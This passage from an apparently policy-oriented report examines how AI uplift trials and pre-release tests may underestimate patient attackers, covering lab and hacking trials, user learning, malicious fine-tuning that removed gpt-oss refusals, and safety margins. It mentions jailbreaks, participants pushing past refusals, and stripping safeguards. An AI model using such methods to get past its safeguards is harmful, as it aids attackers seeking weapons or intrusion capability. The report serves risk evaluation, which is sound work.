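Participants' opinions are harder to attribute to the study's short length. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it, and extra weeks with a chatbot would not change that.

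The chat transcripts suggest another explanation, that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the cloning task for SecureBio and RAND. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Notebooks showed that only 33 used the right pieces in their final attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method.

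Twelve of these 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of the 56. So hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than the first analysis implied, at least for people who got that far. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. If they are right, repeating the eight-week trial with newer models could show more uplift than running a longer trial with the old ones. Parry and colleagues' forecasters, however, expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of people using models would finish in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030.

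Participants also used the models fairly lightly. They averaged 23 prompts a day, and 40 per cent never uploaded a photograph, although sick cells or a failed experiment would be obvious things to photograph and ask about. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, while AISI allowed 50 million for a single attempt at a hacking task. A person's chat and an automated attack use tokens differently, but the comparison shows how little of the models' capacity anyone in the trial used.

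The trial was probably too short and too small to measure how much models help with the whole sequence. It gives less reason to think that the participants would have gained a lot from another eight weeks of using the same models in the same way. A determined user would differ from the participants in skill and persistence as well as in hours, and the trial was not designed to measure how much people improve at using a model over months.

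### Novices who did worse than the model alone

The computer-based trial gives the clearest evidence that ordinary participants fall short of what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues gave novices access to several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written tasks over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each.

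Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those without. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, because accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is closer to three and a half times, though still a large effect. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, novices without them 5.1 per cent, and expert virologists without them 22.2 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have beaten the novices with more time.

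On most tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who were using models. In molecular biology, the model scored 49 per cent and the novices 25, so a novice who copied its answers would have done about twice as well. The novices sometimes overruled good advice, and about half said they felt unsure when different models disagreed. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, where novices using models scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.

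This kind of trial therefore measures the model and its user together, and the user can be what limits the result. An attacker who knew when to trust the model could have done better in the same amount of time.

Participants recorded their best answer at regular intervals, and on most tests the scores of people with models kept rising while those of people without them hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence that stopping early understates uplift, although it covers hours, not months. The main exception was a long virology task, on which the group with models got slightly worse over time and finished slightly behind, scoring 53 per cent against 58. Both groups had the key scientific paper for that task, so the models may have added little.

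The written results depend on only ten people, and none of the work was done in a laboratory, but the contrast with Active Site's trial is still informative. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. An attacker who needs both would gain most on the digital steps, so the physical steps would limit the whole plan.

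### Beginners and hackers

As in Active Site's study, too few participants finished the tasks in the hacking trial that Aguirre and colleagues ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools, attempted three attack chains, each leading from first steps to a complete break-in. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so the trial couldn't measure uplift on them. With six months of practice, at least some participants might have finished them.

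On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. The novices gained most on the first few questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave beginners basic skills or the motivation to keep going. If so, a short trial might end just as people become able to learn on their own, and so not measure what they would have achieved later.

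Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those participants needed three or more further messages to get past them. An attacker using an open-weight model with its refusals already removed would not lose that time.

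These results came out in May 2026, when the models in the trial, such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were already old. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest practice network without a human attacker, so a trial of how much AI helps beginners may no longer measure the greater danger.

### Trials take longer than releases

Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's trial, writes in an article for METR that rigorous trials can take many weeks, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Developers used to rely on written tests, on which models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, so a good score doesn't show whether a novice could use the model's advice. The obvious way to find out is a trial with people.

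Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, or roughly $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit 153 people before the eight weeks of sessions could begin. Even with all of that ready in advance, the 39 sessions alone would have taken thirteen times as many working days as the UK institute had with Claude Opus 4.6.

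Righetti considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial. Two well-known sets of biology questions cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million to develop, so the trial's price is not unusual. Most of the costs are fixed, and testing another model with the same participants would add little to the total. A year-long trial, however, would require paying participants and running a laboratory for more than six times as long.

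Longer trials are also harder to interpret because the models change while people are using them. Active Site's participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. If their performance had suddenly improved that month, nobody could have told whether practice or a better model was responsible. Researchers can avoid this by keeping one version throughout, but the results of a year-long trial would then describe a model that attackers had stopped using.

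Other researchers have met the same difficulties. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in summer 2025. The interviewees said that models kept changing, that participants' skill with AI varied and also kept changing, and that it was increasingly hard to keep comparison groups away from AI. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. Researchers did not expect to publish three of them, for security or commercial reasons, so the public record is incomplete.

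Righetti proposes running trials on a regular schedule alongside the quicker tests for each release. That would suit models whose safeguards a developer can still tighten after a worrying result. It would not help with an open-weight model, because a trial that ends three months after release comes too late to change anything.

### No trial of experts in a laboratory

Every published laboratory trial has used novices. None has compared how trained biologists, alone or in teams, perform lab work with and without a model. Yet OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons both concern people with such training.

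Written trials suggest that trained people do gain something from using a model. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, biologists scored significantly higher with a model, although reviewers judged none of the best plans fully workable. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained 0.88 points out of ten in accuracy and students 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* offers the plausible explanation that people with some university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site's novices found this difficult when the models recommended the wrong DNA.

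In the hacking trial, by contrast, novices gained more than technical participants. Both patterns could be real, because feedback comes faster in hacking than in laboratory work. A beginner at hacking can soon discard bad advice, while in biology it helps more to have the training to recognise bad advice before acting on it. If this is right, trials of novices could overstate how much hackers in general gain from a model and understate how much biologists gain.

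Righetti says trials of expert teams would be harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and the work could be dangerous enough to need close oversight. A trial of twenty teams of five, with everyone working full time for six months, would take 96,000 hours, four times the total for Active Site's participants, and could still detect only a large difference. If one of the ten teams without a model succeeded, six of the ten with one would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant, even on the lenient one-sided test that Active Site used.

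Aguirre and colleagues deliberately studied people below the level of expert hackers, so their trial doesn't cover the state-backed groups described earlier or the more skilled criminals. The three large trials of 2026 gave people ready-made models, but a serious attacker might fine-tune a model or build a scaffold around it. No trial has followed anyone for as long as the nine months that one group spent attacking Vietnamese infrastructure.

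Researchers could start with something smaller than a full weapons project. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For biology, that might mean giving PhD-level researchers one difficult but harmless laboratory step, with and without a model, for several weeks. Such a trial wouldn't test teamwork or invention, but it would show whether the gains experts make on paper carry over to lab work. Individual researchers are also much easier to recruit than whole teams.

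## How much better do people get at using a model over months?

Active Site's participants had eight weeks to get used to their models, while someone planning an attack may have a year. Even if the developer never changes the model in that time, the attacker's skill, the know-how that users share, and the tools people build on top of the model can all improve.

Skill at using a model means knowing how to divide a job into steps it can manage, what background to give it, and which answers to check, and attackers gain this skill through practice. Once somebody publishes a prompt that works, a person who first opens the model a year after release can copy it that day without any practice. Tools can help people with even less ability. The scaffold that made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting software flaws would have helped anyone who could install it.

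In the earlier notation, skill with AI is one entry in r, so practice moves an attacker along the curve C(r). Published tips and tools raise the curve itself, even for attackers whose own resources stay the same. Testers can prepare for skilled attackers by hiring people who have used similar models for years, but this doesn't prepare them for tools that appear after the release.

### Do long-standing users get better results?

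*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), part of the company's Economic Index series, compared newer and long-standing users of Claude. It sampled a million conversations from one week in February 2026 and counted anyone who had signed up at least six months earlier as long-standing. These users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. With further adjustments for the model, country and type of use, it was about 4 points.

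An improvement of four percentage points could matter in a long plan. If practice raised an attacker's chance of completing each of ten steps from 80 to 84 per cent, the chance of completing all ten would rise from 11 to 17 per cent.

But the comparison can't show that long-standing users had learned anything, because Anthropic looked at different people at one moment. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Departures alone could produce most of the gap. Suppose that 50 of 100 new users succeed 70 per cent of the time, the other 50 succeed 50 per cent of the time, and nobody ever improves. The average is 60 per cent. If 10 of the stronger users and 30 of the weaker ones leave within six months, the average among those who stay is

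(40 × 70 + 20 × 50) / 60 ≈ 63 per cent

Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects to separate them from learning as it collects more data.

### Following the same people

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) avoided much of this difficulty by following 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. To find new users, it left out anyone active in the previous three months. Individuals' task completion rose by only 0 to 2 per cent, and the complexity of their messages by only 6 to 10 per cent. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large, and the heavy users already stood out early. This suggests that much of Anthropic's gap could come from which users stay rather than from individuals improving.

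The measure of success was poor, however. A model labelled each conversation as complete or not, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only 62 per cent of the time. Many requests also left little room for skill, because simple factual lookups made up 62 per cent of tasks at the start of the period and 49 per cent at the end.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found similarly fixed habits in how people word their requests. In about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 users of a free chat service in 2023 and 2024, people settled on a few phrasings within a handful of sessions and mostly kept to them. The study didn't measure whether those phrasings worked, and even its regular users had a median of only 14 sessions.

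Most of these people had no strong reason to improve, whereas an attacker whose exploit keeps failing does. The Changsha group tested and adjusted its agents systematically, but other attackers may be less methodical and settle for the first approach that partly works.

People seem to trust a model more the longer they use it. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent. An attacker who stops approving every step can run more attempts at once, but may also miss more of the model's mistakes.

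### Trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

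Practice didn't obviously reduce the slowdown in METR's trial. It was similar when METR left out up to the first eight tasks each person did with AI, and it didn't shrink over the first 50 hours with Cursor, the main coding tool in the trial. One developer with more than 50 hours' experience worked about 25 per cent faster with AI. But a second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. Including that person's tasks reduced the speedup among experienced users to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether highly skilled users work faster with AI.

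Even a real speedup among experienced users might not mean that attackers become more dangerous with practice. People who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, which would lower B(r) and raise the measured uplift even if C(r) stayed the same.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
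|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of them who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The returning developers appear to have improved, but the trial can't separate the effect of their extra months of practice from that of newer models and better coding agents. Their lead over the new developers doesn't show that experience helped either, because the new group worked on a wider range of projects and the two groups' intervals overlap.

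METR calls the results very weak evidence about the size of any improvement. In a survey, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other people refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore probably understates the benefit of AI, and it lacks many of the keenest users, who would be the best guide to what a practised attacker could do.

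In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. These estimates also combine the effects of better models and greater skill, and the first trial showed how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their work. METR's staff, who presumably had that trial in mind, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

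### Warming up

A narrower problem with short tests is that participants need time to get used to the set-up. Zhang argues that this can make testers underestimate real attackers, but doesn't measure how long it takes.

The problem shrinks quickly as tests get longer. If people achieve nothing for the first w hours and then work at a steady pace, a test of H hours loses a fraction w/H of its time. The table assumes a four-hour warm-up. The last column instead shows the effect of continued learning, assuming people work 10 per cent faster each time their total practice doubles.

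| Length of test | Time lost to warm-up | Speed of an attacker with 1,000 hours' practice, compared with participants at the end of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 40 hours | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 156 hours | 3% | 1.3 times |

A long warm-up could ruin a one-day test but would hardly affect a trial as long as Active Site's. Testers can also remove much of the warm-up by holding practice sessions before the test. Continued learning would be harder to allow for, but there is little evidence for it, and Active Site found no significant link between heavier use of the models and success.

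METR's first trial is some evidence that people don't need long to get used to a model, since leaving out the early tasks changed the result little. But those developers had received training in Cursor and already knew their projects. A novice in an unfamiliar laboratory has much more to get used to.

### Tips and tools that spread

People can learn from others much faster than they learn alone. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes an experiment in an introductory programming course, where students received one of four kinds of brief instruction in writing prompts that would help them learn. Average scores for their prompts immediately rose by 8 to 51 percentage points, and gains of 6 to 24 points remained six weeks later. The experiment scored the prompts, not what students achieved with them, and the most effective method lost more than half its benefit. Still, a new attacker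 might learn from a good guide in an afternoon what earlier users took months to work out.

Tools can make some skills unnecessary. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages in its chat and Cowork products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Part of the difference comes from Claude Code's heavier use of stronger models. But even among conversations with Anthropic's Sonnet models, Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale of how much the AI decided for itself. Greater autonomy doesn't guarantee better results, and the products may attract different users. Still, an attacker with a good agent no longer has to learn how to guide a model through every round.

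Righetti suggests in the METR article on trials that outside developers could take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Nobody has measured this delay for dangerous tasks. But the gains from tools and computing power could easily exceed those from practice. In AISI's hacking example, one doubling of the token budget added about 5.4 points, slightly more than the raw gap between long-standing and newer users of Claude. The tasks are very different, so the comparison is rough.

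### How long does the advantage last?

New models appear so often that few people will practise with one for years. In Zhang's figures from 272 American terrorism cases, a quarter of the planning periods lasted 286 days or more. Several new models would probably be released while an attacker planned for that long today. The attacker would need to revise some habits, since Zhu and colleagues found that people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began experimenting with their wording again.

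This limits how much anyone can improve with a particular hosted model, though an attacker can keep an open-weight one indefinitely. The limit is less reassuring for the developer of the next model, because users will bring skills and tools from earlier ones. Participants who are new to AI would represent those users poorly even on the day of release.

Better models may also require less skill from their users. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Users increasingly left the model to infer what they wanted, and the share of prompts that explicitly stated the requested action fell by 14.9 percentage points. In contrast, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that later prompts were longer and had more detailed instructions, and that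 heavy users tended to reuse templates. Both trends could be real if regular users refine their templates while casual users rely on the model to work out what they mean. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's practice network without a human attacker, so in that case there was no operator who could get better at prompting.

Knowing the subject of a task still seems to matter when people direct a model's work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When users appeared to be novices in the subject of their task, 15 per cent of sessions ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests. Users who appeared to have intermediate knowledge or better succeeded in 28 to 33 per cent of sessions. Having a software job mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in such jobs succeeded 34 per cent of the time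 and others 29 per cent. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

That expertise was specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. Someone who has spent a year building websites with a model may be no better than a new user at judging its advice on growing a virus. They may also have little practice in getting past refusals, which are rarer in ordinary work. More of hackers' experience probably carries over, because legitimate programming and security testing use many of the same skills as an attack.

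None of these studies measured learning by malicious users or by people playing that role. Cases such as the nine-month campaign against Vietnam show how long some attackers persist, but not how quickly they improve. If the pattern in Claude Code holds for dangerous work, an attacker with months available might gain more from studying the subject than from practising prompts, and could use the model as a tutor. Most of the measured benefit came with intermediate knowledge, which is a more realistic goal for a patient novice than expertise.

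## What do evaluators have that attackers lack?

Testers have some advantages that attackers can't gain by studying, practising or waiting. Testers can use a helpful-only model, read its reasoning, hire experts openly and check its answers against known solutions. Someone misusing a hosted model has to get past its refusals and filters in secret, and may lose their account. On some tasks, the testers' advantages could be worth more than months of extra work.

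In the test of GPT-6.2 Astra described earlier, SecureBio received a variant without any biological safeguards as well as versions with full protections. On the task of evading DNA screening, the unprotected variant scored 69.8 per cent, while the fully protected versions refused every request. An ordinary user would have had to defeat the safeguards to discover what the testers learned, although SecureBio warns that jailbreaks might achieve this.

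Evaluators also know the right answers, so they can count a model as successful if one of a dozen attempts works, even when an attacker could not tell which one had worked. Such scores can overstate what an attacker would get from the model.

Because testers know the answers, they can also give the model hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes simulated networks that a model attacks with only a goal, with a rough plan, or with part of the solution already written. If a model fails even with the plan, an attacker who spent months working out the same plan would probably fail with that model too.

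Finally, evaluators can recruit specialists openly, which would be very difficult for a terrorist group. For one biology test, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down laboratory procedures they had used. Another 12 people answered its questions to set a human baseline.

### OpenAI's attempt to outspend the attacker

OpenAI used several of these advantages before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it and then tested the result. They call this method malicious fine-tuning.

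OpenAI's study assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Wei and colleagues assumed that an H100 chip costs less than $4.50 an hour. At that price, $1 million buys over 220,000 hours, about a tenth of the 2.1 million hours OpenAI needed to train gpt-oss-120b. The seven-figure sum is the attacker's assumed budget, not what OpenAI spent on the study.

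Wallace and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, with the same system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version for biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

The baseline was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both domains. The table combines results from the paper and the model card.

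| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology (multiple choice) | About equal | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |
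| Professional hacking exercises | 3 points worse | No baseline |
| Five simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | No baseline, but a professional should solve all five |

Training improved the biology scores substantially, mostly because the model no longer refused and had learned to browse better. It barely improved the hacking scores. The original model had never refused those tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues also tried three other ways of raising the hacking scores, and none added more than 4 percentage points.

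OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model was below the High threshold, and it was only slightly ahead of existing open-weight models in biology. OpenAI released the original version. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the rival models, so those models could have been more dangerous than their scores implied. But they warned that a series of releases could gradually become dangerous even if each one added little.

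Less reassuringly, they estimated that 367 attempts per exercise would bring the success rate on professional hacking exercises to 75 per cent. At the $6 an attempt used in the earlier example, that would cost about $2,200 per exercise, a tiny part of a seven-figure budget. However, so many attempts would be hard to hide on a live system.

### What the reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw an early draft and details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked most urgent.

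METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted 9 of those as adopted, while METR counted 8. In response to the reviews, OpenAI added training data on faulty protocols and a new test of the same skill, and separated refusals from genuine failures. It did not apply stronger scaffolding to every test, saying it expected limited gains.

METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI had not published what score would classify a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had registered internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. The threshold matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The classification therefore depended heavily on the remaining test, which had only 108 questions about errors in published protocols.

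The review's narrow scope favours a patient attacker. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, so reviewers could not ask for a new dataset that would take six months to build. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and publishes the result. An attacker could then misuse the retrained model without paying for the retraining.

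METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to the confidential draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

### Has anyone done the same since?

At least one other developer has published a similar but more limited test. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions of its open-weight Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The account describes removing refusals, which is the first half of OpenAI's method, but not training the models on the dangerous tasks themselves. The safety organisation FAR.AI also tested Inkling for weapons and hacking risks.

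*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, so at least one major open-weight developer has endorsed the principle.

Researchers have also fine-tuned specialised biological models, which learn from data such as protein sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* tests whether attackers can recover abilities that developers tried to prevent by leaving out dangerous training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that such filtering worked on protein models but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

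These studies are relevant to a gap in OpenAI's work. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues did not test what would happen if an attacker trained the model on the removed material. They had some evidence that this might not help much, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without the same reduction in biology data. But they listed extra training on the removed documents as a possible source of further gains.

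All of these results depend on the model. In 2025, gpt-oss and o3 could not break into any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without help. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into a much harder one, so a similar study of a model that strong could easily reach a different conclusion.

### Has training already drawn out most of the ability?

OpenAI's weak results in hacking support a wider argument about reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt a huge number of tasks and reinforces what works. Few attackers could match elicitation on this scale, and everyone who uses the model benefits from it. If developers have already found most of the ability that is easy to reach, neither testers nor attackers will find much more.

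As described earlier, a new scaffold greatly improved the older GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit software flaws. For gpt-oss, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, extra training and scaffolding added only a few points. The two used different tests, and GPT-4 Turbo's original scaffold may have been unusually poor, but the smaller gain for gpt-oss is what we would expect if the argument is right.

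AISI found that recent models gained more than older ones from very large token budgets. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made clever scaffolds less valuable and long runs more valuable. That would help well-funded attackers more than those who rely on clever scaffolding.

The argument also works best for tasks whose answers software can check. A program can test whether code runs or an exploit works, and reward the model immediately. It can't easily tell whether a plan for months of laboratory work would succeed, and developers have little commercial reason to train models on covert weapons projects, so more ability may remain hidden in these areas.

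Evaluators can roughly limit this uncertainty by assuming that better elicitation would make a model as good at untidy tasks as it already is at checkable ones. AISI estimated that the best models can do hacking tasks that take an expert about 14 hours, so evaluators would assume these models can also do weapon planning that takes an expert 14 hours. This gives a working but unproven ceiling, which may be too high for strong models to reassure anyone.

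### Knowledge that money does not buy

Attackers may also get less from their time and money than their budgets suggest. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, makes this case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), using interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In her account, biological weapons programmes have rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them, so success depends on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to write down. People usually acquire it by working alongside someone who has it.

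Knowledge spreads when teams stay together and talk freely, but a covert programme has to restrict who knows what. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy therefore slows a programme down, and Aum Shinrikyo's failures fit this account. In a related argument from 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi suggested that the ability to design nuclear weapons could partly disappear if experienced designers were not replaced.

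In the earlier notation, C(r) rises slowly with money and time if the attacker lacks experience. A test team with a proper laboratory and experienced staff could then be ahead of a much richer attacker.

AI could weaken both obstacles. In SecureBio's test of practical virology, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent and experts scored 21.6 per cent. But a written test can cover only the tacit knowledge that someone has put into words. Active Site's novices still struggled with lab work when they had leading models from 2025, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies outside what a written test can cover.

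Organisational barriers may be easier to get round. The Yemeni engineers described earlier used copies of Claude in place of software staff, and a program doesn't have to be recruited or trusted with a secret as a colleague does. The developer of a hosted model may be monitoring its use, but a group can avoid that risk by running a model on its own computers. Using models in place of staff would help most with planning and analysis, and least with the handling of organisms that Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises.

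The argument is also much weaker for hacking, where feedback is quick and people can copy a working tool exactly.

### Which advantages survive?

Outside testers have not always had the access that this case assumes. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that outside testers mainly tested models with the safeguards still on. Even a model that Meta described as free of guardrails in one set of cybersecurity tests still refused some requests.

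Access has since improved for at least some evaluators. OpenAI switched off its biological filters for the testing in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and supplied a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. But outside testers still rarely report training a leading closed model on dangerous tasks. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI did the training, and outsiders reviewed the method or tested the finished model.

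| Advantage | Outside testers | Attacker using a hosted model | Attacker with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that does not refuse | Increasingly | Only after getting past safeguards | Yes, after some training |
| Training on the dangerous task | Seldom | At most through a monitored service | Yes, with enough data and skill |
| The model's raw reasoning | Sometimes | Often not | Yes |
| No monitoring or bans | Yes | No | Yes |
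| Experts hired openly | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Known answers and hints | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |

The advantages in the first four rows largely disappear once an attacker has the weights. Theft could be even worse than publication because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, a thief might take a version from before the developer added safeguards. The attacker would then have the same helpful-only model that gave testers their advantage.

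The advantages in the last two rows are more durable, but they have exceptions. A state can employ experts legally, even if it hides what they are working on. Answer keys exist only for problems that somebody has already solved, so they help less with a new kind of weapon.

Attackers who have a model's weights may still lack the means to use them well. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced attackers. But only one professional team needs to remove a model's safeguards, because it can then publish the altered copy for everyone else.

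According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models. They could then practise in private and risk a ban from the hosted service only once they had a promising method.

### How many months is special access worth?

Suppose that special access adds A points to a test score, and that each doubling of effort adds b points. The access is then worth as much as multiplying the testers' effort by

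2^(A/b)

The table applies this to a three-week test.

| Points added by access | Equivalent test length at 3 points per doubling | At 6 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 10 | 30 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 20 | 6 years | 30 weeks |

The best of the additional hacking methods added four points for gpt-oss. AISI's hacking example had a slope of about 5.4 points per doubling. If both figures applied to the same test, such a method would make three weeks of testing equivalent to about five, which is little help against an attacker with six months. This is only a rough guide because the figures come from different models and tests.

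The DNA-screening task is at the other extreme. The testers led anyone who could not get past the safeguards by almost 70 points, and no realistic amount of extra effort on the task itself would have closed that gap. But a single working jailbreak could remove most of it in a day. The testers' lead over users of a hosted model can therefore be very large and still disappear suddenly.

Each advantage also replaces only one kind of work. A helpful-only model saves the time an attacker would spend on refusals, a hint can replace weeks of planning, and an answer key removes the need to check results in a laboratory. None of them produces a better scaffold or new specialist data. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's training system and still listed simple scaffolds and small datasets among their limitations. Their hacking data, for example, included no real software flaws unknown to the software's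 makers. A skilled attacker could spend the extra months collecting such examples and building tools around them.

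## How can a release decision allow for attackers who will try harder than the testers?

Developers have to decide on a release before any attacker has spent those extra months. Some have estimated what the extra work would add and allowed for it, and some have released the model in ways that would reduce the damage if the estimate were wrong, though developers often do both.

### Adding a safety margin

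A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between a measured result and a capability threshold to allow for what the test missed. Let m be the testers' score, b the number of points that each doubling of effort adds, and h_A and h_E the effort of the attackers and evaluators. Let s be an allowance for methods that nobody has tried yet. The model passes if

m + b × log₂(h_A / h_E) + s < T

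Suppose a model completes 35 per cent of the tasks in a hacking suite and the threshold is 50 per cent. The testers had three weeks, and the developer expects attackers to spend thirty. Ten times the effort is about 3.3 doublings. If s is zero, the result depends only on b.

| Points per doubling | Expected gain | Adjusted score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 45% | Passes |
| 4.5 | 15 | 50% | On the threshold |
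| 6 | 20 | 55% | Fails |

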